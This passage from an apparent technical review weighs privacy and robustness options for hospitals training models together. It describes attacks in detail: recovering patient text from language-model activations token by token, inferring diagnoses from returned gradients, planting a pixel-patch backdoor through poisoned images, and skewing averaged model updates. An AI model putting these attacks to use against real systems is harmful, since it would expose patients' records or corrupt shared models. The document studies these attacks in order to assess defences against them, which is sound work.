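Hospitals may also want to train a language model on doctors' notes. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and the hidden states at the cut are the activations. Many people assumed that deep layers mix the text too thoroughly for anyone to recover it.

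Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this assumption is wrong for decoder-only transformers, the usual design, in which each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of a text s, in a model with parameters θ. If s and s′ are different texts, then

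r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability one, provided that the parameters start at random. Any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this.

Suppose a toy model encodes two texts as 3 and 5 and multiplies each by θ. The results are equal only if θ is exactly zero, which a random draw almost never gives. In a real transformer, the difference between two hidden states is also a smooth function of the parameters. This kind of function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw misses it. The proof rules out zero everywhere by giving one setting of the parameters that separates the two texts. It then shows that training steps almost never move the parameters onto the thin set.

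The theorem fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical starting numbers, and its proof does not cover rounding. But Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of texts and found no two with the same hidden state. Rounding the models' parameters to 4 or 8 bits did not produce a match either.

Different hidden states do not by themselves tell an attacker how to find the text. The team's algorithm, SIPIT, finds it one token at a time:

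1. Try candidates for the first token until one gives the observed hidden state.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for the next one.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

Recovering a 20-token text takes at most a million trials with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered 100 out of 100 such texts from the small version of GPT-2, an older language model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter texts from each of two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

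SIPIT needs the model's parameters and the hidden state of every token. Split learning sends all the hidden states, and the parameters are often public because the hospital started from a published model. SIPIT is no longer guaranteed to recover the text once the noise exceeds half the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens.

### How much text attackers recovered

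Several papers test whether the client's text can be recovered. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the client the first five layers of newer models and searches for the whole text at once. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) splits GPT-2 after its third or sixth layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tries to recover the text from GPT-2's last layer.

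| Model | Cut after | Text | Activations only | With returned gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | layer 3 | 32-token Wikipedia passages | 97.4% of tokens, 43% of passages complete | 98.3%, 56% |
| GPT-2 | layer 6 | the same | 94.2% of tokens, 14% of passages complete | 97.4%, 38% |
| GPT-2 | layer 12 | first 10 tokens of web texts | 97.5% of texts complete | — |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 30 billion parameters | layer 5 | conversations between patients and doctors | 98–100% of tokens | — |
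| Falcon3, 1 to 10 billion parameters | layer 5 | the same | 92–99% of tokens | — |

Gradients help the attacker because a language model is trained to predict the next token, so the gradient at one position contains a hint about the token that follows. Politis and Pappas took half of the attacker's candidates from this hint. A small gain in accuracy per token greatly increases the share of passages recovered in full, since all 32 tokens must be right. If errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy per token would recover 15% of passages in full, and 97.4% would recover 43%.

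The first token, which has no earlier gradient to help recover it, was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions at layer 6, though in a third of those cases only by a leading space. At the last layer, most failures were common function words such as articles, which the model represents by similar numbers. Words with specific content, such as a diagnosis, were recovered almost perfectly. With a faster setting, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered only 35% of the web texts and 10% of Wikipedia sentences.

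Weak attacks can make a system look safe. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) used a simpler decoder at layer 6 and recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and 65% in program code. The decoder recovered all the tokens in artificial clinical notes, but those notes followed fixed templates, so the result does not predict the rate for real records.

An attacker can recover text from a model's hidden states even without its parameters. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a translation model to do this and scored 81.6 out of 100 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. With the parameters of a Llama-3 model, they recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer with a score of 86.9.

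### How gradients reveal labels

In vertical learning, the party with the images often doesn't have the labels. Suppose a clinic knows which patients have a rare disease and an imaging centre has their scans. The classifier gives each patient a probability p of having the disease, and the true label y is 1 or 0. If the clinic's side has a single layer with weights v, the gradient it returns for each patient is

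(p − y) · v.

With p = 0.01, a healthy patient's gradient is 0.01·v and a sick patient's is −0.99·v, which is 99 times as long and points the other way. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) describes the attack that uses length, which works because a rare class has larger gradients. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) describes an attack that compares gradients or activations with one another and works both during and after training. Both attackers follow the protocol, so the clinic would not notice.

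Model-sharing adds up the gradients of many patients, but split learning returns a separate gradient for each patient. Ma and colleagues describe a defence that adds noise so that gradients for both classes have the same expected length, but this may not hide the difference in their directions.

In the U-shaped version, the hospital sends gradients to the coordinator, and these can leak information. Politis and Pappas (2026) studied such a system in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*. The trusted side compressed its activations, added noise and mixed 32 real rows with 48 decoys in each message. An attack on the activations recovered only about one more token per hundred than always guessing the same token. But the loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the coordinator could pick out the real rows every time. Clipping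 the gradients and adding noise closed this leak and raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01. Politis and Pappas did not test several other kinds of attack, including ones that combine many training steps.

The hospitals' requirements assume a malicious coordinator, which can also return false gradients that steer the hospital's layers towards activations from which the inputs are easy to reconstruct.

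### Deeper cuts, noise and decoys

Running more layers on the client helps against simple attacks. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a small decoder recovered about 59% of tokens when the client ran two layers, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The decoder processed each token separately, so these figures are a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. Depth alone gives little protection against an attacker who has the parameters and enough time, as the results at GPT-2's last layer show. Fan and colleagues also set half of the activations to zero, and their attack still recovered 70% of the tokens in general questions after seven layers, compared with 99% after two.

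Random noise protects the text only when it also ruins the output. On the smallest Qwen3 model, noise with a variance of 0.1 left 87% of the tokens recoverable. A variance of 1 cut that to 3%, but the model answered a question about horror films with text about a profitable investment. With the same variance, 68% of the tokens were still recoverable from a small Falcon3 model.

| Defence | What remained recoverable | Cost |
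|---|---|---|
| Compressing 768 numbers per token to 64–256 | 19–69% of tokens, depending on the layer | Not part of the comparison |
| Mixing each activation with a decoy | 83–91% of tokens, at most 1.5% of complete passages | Perplexity up by 27–32% |
| Zeroing 70% of activations, smallest first | 61% of tokens | Answers get worse |
| Zeroing 70%, chosen to mislead the attacker | 15% of tokens | Small, according to Fan and colleagues |

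Politis and Pappas tested the first two defences on GPT-2, and Fan and colleagues tested the last two on the smallest Qwen3 model. With the decoy method, the attacker still found about half to two-thirds of the names and at least 94% of the numbers, although the method would seem successful if only complete passages were counted. Exposing a name or a date of birth from a medical note is enough to do harm.

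The last method, PriPert, keeps the activations that an attacker would find least useful. Fan and colleagues tested it against their own attack, so it is less certain how well it resists attackers who study the defence. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, instead train the client's layers to keep as little information about the text as the task allows, and report up to 35% lower attack success. Neither result comes close to the kind of guarantee the hospitals require.

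### Does differential privacy lose its effectiveness?

Ma and colleagues judge that differential privacy may lose its effectiveness for knowledge-sharing. In one of their examples, a defence that added noise to activations at ε = 1 reduced the leak but also greatly reduced accuracy. The definition of differential privacy applies to any kind of message, so the question is how much noise is needed to satisfy it.

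The smallest message is 512 activations per image. The hospital clips each list of activations to a length of C, so replacing one patient with another can change the message by up to 2C. For ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001, each number needs noise with a standard deviation of 5.4·C, even if the hospital sends it only once. Over 512 numbers, the noise has a length of about 120·C, while the activations have a length of at most C. The average over 10,000 patients with the same diagnosis would contain noise with a length of 1.2·C. Sending new activations in 100 passes would multiply the noise by ten.

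The penalty is so high because each activation belongs to one patient, and nobody else's data can hide it. Secure aggregation cannot help, since the coordinator has to run its layers on each patient's activations separately. Training the hospital's layers with DP-SGD doesn't help either, because it limits what those layers memorise but not what they reveal about the image passing through them.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) explains a common compromise for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or passages. Metric local differential privacy lets the ratio of probabilities for two inputs grow with the distance d between them, up to e^(ε·d), instead of applying the same limit to every pair. With ε = 2, the ratio is at most 2.7 for two similar diagnoses at distance 0.5, but it can reach 22,000 for two very different ones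 at distance 5, which is almost no protection. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related method that replaces words with similar ones before the text enters the model. An ε from such a method is not comparable with the hospitals' limit of 2.

In *FedHypeVAE* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026), each hospital turns its images into embeddings with a fixed pretrained network. The hospitals then jointly train a generator of artificial embeddings with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. On evenly divided abdominal scans, a classifier reached 81.3% accuracy, against 73.3% for federated averaging. When the data were uneven, accuracy was 90.1% against 64.9%, but the average over classes was only 62.1% against 58.7%, so much of the gain came from common classes. The comparison lists no ε for these figures, so it is hard to judge how much privacy protection they include.

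This design avoids the problem because the hospitals no longer send patients' activations. They send noisy updates, which is model-sharing, and then use artificial records, which is data-sharing. Ma and colleagues' judgement therefore holds in practice for activations, but with distillation the hospitals can at least protect the classifier during training.

The hospitals should protect activations as carefully as the images, and send them only to a coordinator that they would trust with the records or that runs its layers in trusted hardware. Split learning is most useful for participants that have weak computers, or that hold different facts about the same patients and so cannot average their models.

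## Sharing results: votes, predictions and finished models

Split learning sends the coordinator information about every patient in every pass over the data. In result-sharing, the hospitals finish training first, then send only votes on public images, answers to outside queries, or the finished classifiers. Votes take up a few kilobytes and can have a strong privacy guarantee, while a finished classifier takes up 44 MB and has no guarantee unless the hospital added noise during training.

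### Teachers that vote on public images

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced PATE, which works as follows:

1. Divide the private records into separate parts and train one classifier, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Ask every teacher for the most likely diagnosis on a public image, and count the votes.
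3. Add random noise to each count and release only the diagnosis with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public images, then train a new classifier, the student, on them.
5. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

Without noise, a label can depend on one patient. If five hospitals vote for pneumonia and four for bronchitis, the result reverses when one of the five switches to bronchitis. Each record belongs to one teacher, so replacing it changes at most one vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. This limit holds even if the teacher has memorised the record, so nobody has to clip gradients or analyse how the teachers learn.

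Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each count. Their bound for one answer corresponds to ρ = 1/σ² in the formula for noisy gradients, so Q answers cost

ε = Q/σ² + 2√(Q · ln(1/δ))/σ.

For 1,000 answers with σ = 100 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 2.2. The hospitals' stricter limits, ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001, require σ = 122.

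If each hospital trains one teacher, the ten votes drown in this noise. Even when all ten agree on a diagnosis, it wins only about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for drawing lots. The hospitals could instead split their images into parts of 100 and train 100 teachers each, which gives 1,000 votes. The probability that noise changes the winner is then at most

½ · Σᵢ erfc((n* − nᵢ)/(2σ)),

where n* is the leading count, nᵢ are the other counts, and erfc is a function that falls from 1 at zero to 0.16 at 1 and 0.005 at 2. Suppose 600 teachers vote for pneumonia and the other 400 spread their votes evenly over nine diagnoses. With σ = 122, noise changes the winner at most 0.6% of the time. If pneumonia leads by only 500 votes to 300, and the remaining 200 votes are spread evenly, the bound is 15%.

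Labeling all 5,000 public images would require σ = 272, and the noise would then overturn even the 600-vote majority about a third of the time. The hospitals should therefore label about 1,000 images and use the other 4,000 as unlabeled training data for the student.

The vote counts are still usable after the noise is added, but the individual teachers are inaccurate. In the 2016 experiments, teachers trained on about 240 handwritten digits each averaged 83.9% accuracy, against 99.2% for a classifier trained on all the digits. Their combined noisy vote reached 93.2%. Medical images are harder to classify than digits, though the hospitals could start every teacher from a network pretrained on public images.

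Pretraining would not help with the rarest disease. Each hospital has about ten images of it, so at most 100 of the 1,000 teachers have seen one and can vote for it. The other 900 votes go to nine diagnoses, so at least one of those must receive 100 or more. The rare disease can tie at best, and the student would hardly ever see its label. The largest test by Papernot and colleagues does not show how PATE treats rare classes, because they removed the classes with the fewest examples, nearly all of which were mislabelled.

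Protecting a whole hospital would take too much noise. One hospital controls 100 of the 1,000 votes, so hiding its participation takes 100 times as much noise, more than the total number of votes. Training one teacher per hospital does not help, because the ratio of noise to votes stays the same. Even a single answer would need noise of σ = 3.8 on ten votes, which could overturn a unanimous result up to 30% of the time. PATE can protect whole participants only when there are several hundred of them.

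### How accurate the students were

| Task | Noise | Answers | ε | Student | Trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Laplace, 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| | Gaussian, 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | |
| House numbers | Laplace, 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| | Gaussian, 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | |
| 150 printed symbols | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
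| | Gaussian, 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | |

The first two tasks used 250 teachers, and the third used 5,000 with about 13,000 images each, so these students had far better teachers than the hospitals could train. Their public images also came from the same collections as the private ones. On the digits, the student was more accurate than the labels it learned from because it also trained on thousands of unlabelled digits. Papernot and colleagues caution that this may work less well on medical data, where nobody designed the categories to look different.

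These values of ε are much lower than a general formula would give. For the house numbers in 2016, the general formula gave about 26 instead of 8.19. When nearly all teachers agree, one changed vote almost never changes the winner, so the answer reveals little. The 2018 method therefore returns a label only if the leading count, after adding noise, passes a threshold of 60% to 80% of the teachers. This saves privacy budget and avoids labels that are often wrong, but the student gets no labels for the images on which the teachers disagree.

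The lower ε depends on the private votes, so it can leak information. The 2018 analysis adds noise to ε before publication, which raises it by less than half. The 2016 figures do not include this increase.

*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of noise distributions on the original votes for digits and house numbers. The choice of distribution hardly affected label accuracy, and Gaussian noise was close to the best.

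The comparison with noisy gradients (DP-SGD) is also close. On CIFAR-10, Bao and Bindschaedler list a teacher-student method with 70.8% accuracy at ε = 2.92, and Rinberg and colleagues report 69.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 3. The teacher-student method also used unlabelled photos from CIFAR-10 itself, which could explain the difference.

### Adding votes that the coordinator cannot see

In the original PATE, one party holds all the teachers and sees every vote. Ten hospitals that don't trust a coordinator can combine their votes with secure aggregation:

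1. For each public image, a hospital counts its 100 teachers' votes and writes them as ten numbers, one per diagnosis.
2. It adds its share of the noise to each number.
3. It masks the numbers and sends them to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator adds the ten messages, which cancels the masks, and picks the diagnosis with the highest total.

The coordinator learns ten noisy totals per image, not just the winner. The formula for ε above accounts for this, but the lower, vote-dependent values are calculated for the case where only the winner becomes public. Hiding the totals would require an additional protocol for comparing encrypted numbers.

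If up to five hospitals may collude or drop out, the other five must add enough noise on their own. Each of the ten then adds noise of 122/√5, or 55, and the total rises to 173 when all ten take part. To keep the total at 122, the hospitals would have to label about 500 images instead of 1,000.

The noise must also be in whole numbers, because the masks work only on whole numbers. Whole-number noise avoids a flaw that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) describe in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*. Common software draws Laplace noise in a way that leaves gaps between the possible values, which an attacker can exploit after a few queries.

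A malicious coordinator could put a patient's image into the public set, as in the attack on distillation, but it would gain little because the privacy guarantee holds no matter which images the teachers label.

### Voting on artificial records

PATE-GAN uses the same kind of voting to create artificial records. A generator produces records, and each teacher, trained on its own part of the real data, votes on whether a record looks real. A student learns from the noisy majority labels to tell real records from artificial ones, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. Neither the student nor the generator has access to real records, so the artificial records have the same ε as the votes.

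Training a generator takes many votes. If 1,000 training steps each use 64 proposed records, the teachers answer 64,000 times, and with σ = 122 the formula gives ε of about 20. Vote-dependent accounting gives a lower ε while the proposals are obviously artificial and the teachers agree. As the generator improves, the teachers disagree more, so each answer adds more to ε. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which PATE-based generators often balanced privacy and usefulness better than DP-SGD, provided that the data could be split effectively among teachers.

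### Answering queries until the budget runs out

Instead of training a student, the hospitals could let outside clinics send images to the teachers, which would return noisy votes. The privacy guarantee of this approach, called private prediction, covers the predictions users see, whereas that of DP-SGD covers the model itself. The teachers can therefore train without noise, as long as nobody outside the hospitals obtains them.

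Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. With σ = 122, the hospitals can give 1,000 answers before ε reaches 2. If the clinics send 200 images a day, that budget lasts five days. After 10,000 answers, ε reaches about 6.8.

Better engineering cannot remove the limit. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which says that enough answers about a database inevitably reveal private information, however harmless each one seems. Suppose only one patient was born on 3 May 1961. An attacker can ask how many patients have HIV, then how many patients not born on that day have it, and subtract to learn that patient's status. A system therefore has to judge each new question together with all the earlier ones. A PATE student avoids this problem because clinics can query it without limit, with no further loss of privacy after the 1,000 answers used to train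 it.

Generating text uses up the budget fastest, because every token counts as an answer. A 500-token letter would use half of the hospitals' 1,000 answers. PMixED, a differentially private method for text, mixes the predictions of separately trained language models with those of a public model. The more tokens it has to cover, the closer its predictions must stay to the public model's.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, tried another kind of privacy guarantee. They assigned 2,064 records to 128 overlapping sets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a copy of the small GPT-2 on each set. They treat one copy, picked at random, as the real one, and the attacker tries to infer which records it was trained on. For each token, the public model lists 200 candidates and every copy votes for one of them. If all 128 copies agree,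 as they did for about 83% of tokens, the attacker learns nothing from the answer about which copy is real, so it needs no noise. Otherwise the system adds noise to the real copy's vote, calibrated to how much the copies disagree.

The guarantee limits I, the average information that the released text carries about which copy is real. An attacker who starts from even odds on whether a record was used is then right with probability at most

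½ + √(I/2).

At the strictest setting, each token may add 2⁻³² nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A million tokens then add at most 0.00023 nats, which limits the attacker's success to 51.08%. The system predicted 42.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a copy trained without protection on all 2,048 articles in the records.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared it with PMixED at a looser setting, which limits membership inference to 73% for both methods. In this test the models sampled their tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, so all the accuracies are lower. The public model alone scored 24.4%.

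| Tokens released | PMixED | PAC-private method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 25.1% | 30.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.5% | 30.9% |

The advantage is large, but the method's guarantee is weaker than differential privacy, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani acknowledge. It assumes that chance decided which half of the records the real copy saw, whereas differential privacy holds for any dataset. PMixED might do better with more data, since Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran it with at most 32 models, while its developers used 80.

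The new method is also a poor fit for the ten hospitals. Each of the 128 sets draws on the whole collection, so one party has to hold every hospital's records.

The guarantee also does not stop the system from repeating private text. In one test, the researchers forced the copies that had trained on a certain string to reproduce it perfectly. At a moderately strict setting, an attacker could not tell whether the real copy had trained on the string, but the system released the string about half the time either way. If the string were a patient's name, readers could still see it.

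### Exchanging finished models once

A hospital can also upload its finished classifier.

| What a hospital sends, once | Size |
|---|---|
| One label for each of 5,000 public images | 5 kB |
| Ten masked vote counts for each of 5,000 images | 100 kB |
| The finished classifier | 44 MB |

Even the classifier takes up only a hundredth of the 4.4 GB that each hospital uploads in 100 rounds of model-sharing. The figures for labels and counts again exclude the 500 MB of public images.

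If the clinics share their models only once, no later round can correct a bad combination. Averaging the parameters is risky because classifiers that train to the end separately end up with very different parameters. Keeping all ten classifiers and averaging their probabilities avoids this, but every clinic must then store 440 MB and do ten times the computing for each prediction. If the public images resemble the private ones, the coordinator can instead use them to distil the ten classifiers into one student model.

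Differences between the hospitals remain a problem. If only three hospitals have treated a certain disease, the other seven classifiers cannot recognise it and will assign its images to other diagnoses, often with high confidence. If four of them choose the same wrong diagnosis, they outvote the three that can recognise the disease. For each disease, the coordinator could count only the votes of hospitals that have treated it, but the hospitals would then have to disclose which diseases they have treated.

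Sending generators instead of classifiers removes this conflict. The coordinator draws artificial images from all ten generators and trains one classifier on the mixture, and a hospital that never saw the disease contributes no images of it. However, anyone who receives a generator can inspect its parameters and draw as many images as they like, so it can reveal more than a fixed set of artificial images.

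Finished models need their own protection. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that the combined output of an ensemble may hide individual records while the internals of each model still expose them, which is why PATE keeps its teacher models secret. Hospitals that publish their classifiers have to train them with DP-SGD, with the same loss of accuracy as in distillation.

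### What unprotected labels and samples reveal

A classifier that returns only a label, without scores, still leaks information about which images were in its training data. The simplest attacker guesses that an image was one of them whenever the label is correct. If the classifier is right on every training image and on 80% of new ones, and half the images tested are training images, this attacker is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

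A more effective attack is to submit altered copies of the image, for example slightly rotated or shifted by a few pixels. Classifiers tend to give the same label to more of these copies if they trained on the original. A classifier might keep its label for 18 of 20 altered copies of a training image but only 12 of 20 copies of a new one. A coordinator that chooses the public set could include the 20 copies in it and get a hospital's labels for them from its one-byte votes.

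When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced complete memorisation of a string and switched off the noise, releasing a single token revealed almost perfectly whether the real copy had trained on the string. This worst case did not arise by itself. Before they forced it, repeating such strings up to 64 times in the training data never made any copy vote for them.

Generated samples can give away membership without any access to the model, as the census record with the rare native country showed.

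### Do results give maximum privacy?

Lui and colleagues' claim of "maximum privacy" for result-sharing is too broad, because the class also includes votes and classifiers released without any noise.

The claim has some merit for noisy votes, since the hospitals can fix the number of answers in advance and the student's file is safe to give to the clinics. But ε = 2 is the same formal guarantee whether the noise is added to votes or to model updates, so the choice between the two should depend mainly on accuracy.

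PATE suits the hospitals if their diagnoses are common and pretrained teachers do well with 100 images each. If the rarest disease matters most, noisy updates with secure aggregation are better because training can use all 100 or so images of it at once, although the noise will hide much of what so few patients contribute.

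## Checking contributions from participants who may cheat

Noise and masks protect patients from the coordinator, but they do not stop a dishonest hospital from harming the classifier. The hospitals' third requirement is that one hospital sending false contributions can lower the others' accuracy by at most two percentage points. How hard this requirement is to meet depends on what the hospitals exchange.

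### How much damage one cheat can do

When participants share data, a cheat can send false records. Lui and colleagues used such records to plant a backdoor in a classifier. They stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel patch on 0.5% of the training photos of clothing and labelled the stamped photos "sneaker". The classifier then classified 98.4% of stamped test photos as sneakers. It still classified 91.7% of ordinary photos correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. They then tried four defences.

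| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% altered | Attack success, 5% altered | Accuracy on ordinary photos, 0.5% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| Filtering out suspicious photos | 95.8% | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| MixUp (training on blends of two photos) | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| DP-SGD | 51.3% | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| Filtering and DP-SGD | 87.0% | 98.9% | 88.3% |

Lui and colleagues suggest that MixUp may be more practical than heavy filtering, but in their results it stops almost no attacks. DP-SGD helps when only a few photos are altered because it limits each photo's influence. Every defence failed when 5% of the pooled images were altered, and one of the ten hospitals supplies 10% of the pool.

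Sharing models gives participants a second way to cheat. *Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wang, Pal and colleagues, 2022) lists data poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks, and in model poisoning the participant alters the update itself. If nine hospitals send 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −19, the average is −1. A cheat who can guess the others' updates can therefore set a plain average to any value.

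Averaged logits have the same weakness. If nine hospitals give an image a score of 5 for pneumonia and 0 for bronchitis, and the tenth gives 0 and 100, the averages are 4.5 and 10, and bronchitis wins. If the coordinator averages probabilities instead, one hospital can shift the result by at most ten percentage points, and pneumonia still gets 89%. In split learning, a cheating hospital can send fabricated activations, and the coordinator trains its layers on them. With votes, a hospital that controls 100 of the 1,000 teachers can change a tenth of the votes, provided it can't report more votes than it has teachers.

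Some participants cheat only to get the reward. *DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trainer who adds random noise to the old model so that the file looks new, then claims to have trained it. Others upload a copy of somebody else's work with small changes.

In an open network, one person can also register under many names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Someone who registered eleven fake hospitals would outvote the ten real ones. The ten hospitals can prevent this by fixing the list of members in a contract, which a project open to strangers cannot do.

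Fake identities can also help an attacker steal a model. Some open projects give each participant only a few layers, so that nobody can copy the whole model and the group can charge for its use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have every piece. The paper's defence is to keep changing the pieces so that those copied at different times don't work together. Suppose a model consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, and works by multiplying them. The holders double the first and halve the second, so the numbers become 6 and 2 and their product is still 12. An attacker who copied the 3 before the change and the 2 after it gets 6 instead. Real models need random matrices in place of the factor 2. In the paper's tests, the changes added 1.6% to training time, and turning mismatched pieces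 back into a working model took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

### Combining updates so that one outlier matters less

Suppose five hospitals send the updates 2, 5, 6, 8 and 100 for one parameter, and the last is false.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the four honest updates | 5.25 |
| Mean of all five | 24.2 |
| Median (the middle value) | 6 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and the lowest) | 6.33 |
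| Krum | 6 |
| Centred clipping, limit 5 | 6.5 |
| Truncated loss, cut-off 5 | 5.25 |

Krum selects the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the nearest n − f − 2 other updates, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of cheats Krum should withstand. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses two neighbours. The update 6 scores 1 + 4 = 5, the update 5 scores 10, and the update 100 scores 17,300.

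The coordinator has to choose f, the number of cheats to guard against, in advance, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, so ten hospitals can guard against three cheats and four hospitals against none. With four participants, the median is also the same as a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, since both average the two middle values. This is why *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found nearly identical results for the two methods.

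Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull the result. The result settles at 6.5, where the honest updates pull it down by 5 in total and the false one pulls it up by 5, the maximum. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that the remaining bias from false updates can make the method fail when there are many outliers and the honest participants' data differ strongly. The paper proposes a truncated loss, under which an update beyond the cut-off has no pull.

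The median and the trimmed mean treat each number in an update separately, so an attacker can make changes that are small in every number but large together, according to *SpectralKrum* (2025). In a real update of 11 million numbers, shifting each one by 0.001 moves the model by a total distance of 3.3.

### Honest hospitals that look like cheats

All these rules rely on honest updates resembling one another. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes their robustness on non-identical data as unclear, and hospitals' data are seldom alike. Suppose only the cancer centre treats a certain tumour. For a parameter that helps recognise it, the cancer centre might honestly send 5 while four other hospitals honestly send 0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0, so the classifier never learns the tumour. *SpectralKrum* adds that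 Krum may switch between groups of honest participants, or select an attack placed between the groups as the consensus.

Better rules for combining contributions can reduce the error that cheats cause but cannot remove it. Suppose that nine hospitals send 0 and one sends 10. The correct average is 1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the tenth is cheating. The coordinator sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The unavoidable error grows with the number of cheats and with the differences between honest participants. Once half the participants cheat, the coordinator cannot tell from the messages alone which half is honest.

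The coordinator needs outside information to do better. In FLTrust, which *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes, the server holds a small trusted dataset and checks updates against it. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a dataset to train a benchmark model. Each participant measures how similar its own model is to the benchmark and sends the score with a proof that the calculation is correct. Only participants with good scores upload their models, which saves traffic. The hospitals could ask doctors to label some of the public images, but if the tumour does not appear among those images, the cancer centre would still score badly even if it were honest.

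### Checking updates that nobody may see

Median, trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the coordinator. In the five-number example, the coordinator would learn only that the sum is 121.

The hospitals could reveal only the sums of small groups and take the median of those sums. This works for 10,000 phones in 100 groups of 100. With ten hospitals, two of which may collude with the coordinator, the sum of a group of three could reveal the contribution of its one honest member. With four or more hospitals per group, there are at most two groups, and the median of two values is their average.

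Another way is for each hospital to prove that its hidden update stays within agreed limits:

1. The hospital sends a commitment to each number, a sealed value that reveals nothing and that the hospital cannot change later.
2. It proves that each number is in range. For a number from 0 to 15, it commits to four binary digits, proves that each digit is 0 or 1, and proves that the digits make up the committed number. A similar proof about the sum of the squares limits the length of the whole update.
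3. The coordinator combines the commitments of all hospitals into a commitment to the total, and checks it against the sum that remains after the masks cancel.

The hospitals can run the last check too, which stops the coordinator from announcing a false sum. An update of 11 million parameters at 4 bits each has 44 million binary digits to prove in every round, while vote counts for 1,000 images have only about 70,000.

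Limiting the length of each update reduces the damage from false updates without identifying them. With a limit of 10 in the five-number example, the mean stays between 2.2 and 6.2 whatever the cheat sends. If nine honest hospitals all send updates at the limit in the same direction and a tenth sends the reverse, the average is 80% of the limit, compared with 100% if all ten were honest. If the honest updates are only a third as long as the limit, the average is 20% of the limit, compared with 33%. A tight limit therefore protects much better than a loose one, though it also shortens the updates of unusual hospitals.

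The limit on message length must be loose to allow for privacy noise. Under the hospitals' settings for ε = 2, each hospital adds noise about 40,000·C long to its message, where C is the clipping limit for one image. The sum of 10,000 clipped gradients is at most 10,000·C long. A limit that accepts honest noise therefore also lets a cheat leave out the noise and send a false update about four times as long as any honest update before noise. To prevent this, each hospital has to prove that it clipped every gradient and drew its noise as agreed.

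Dropping the masks lets the coordinator inspect each message, but each message must then carry enough noise on its own to keep its contents private.

| How the hospitals combine updates | Noise in the result, relative to a masked average |
|---|---|
| Masked sum, divided by ten | 1 |
| Average of ten separately protected updates | 3.2 |
| Median of ten separately protected updates | 3.7 |
| Krum, which keeps one protected update | 10 |

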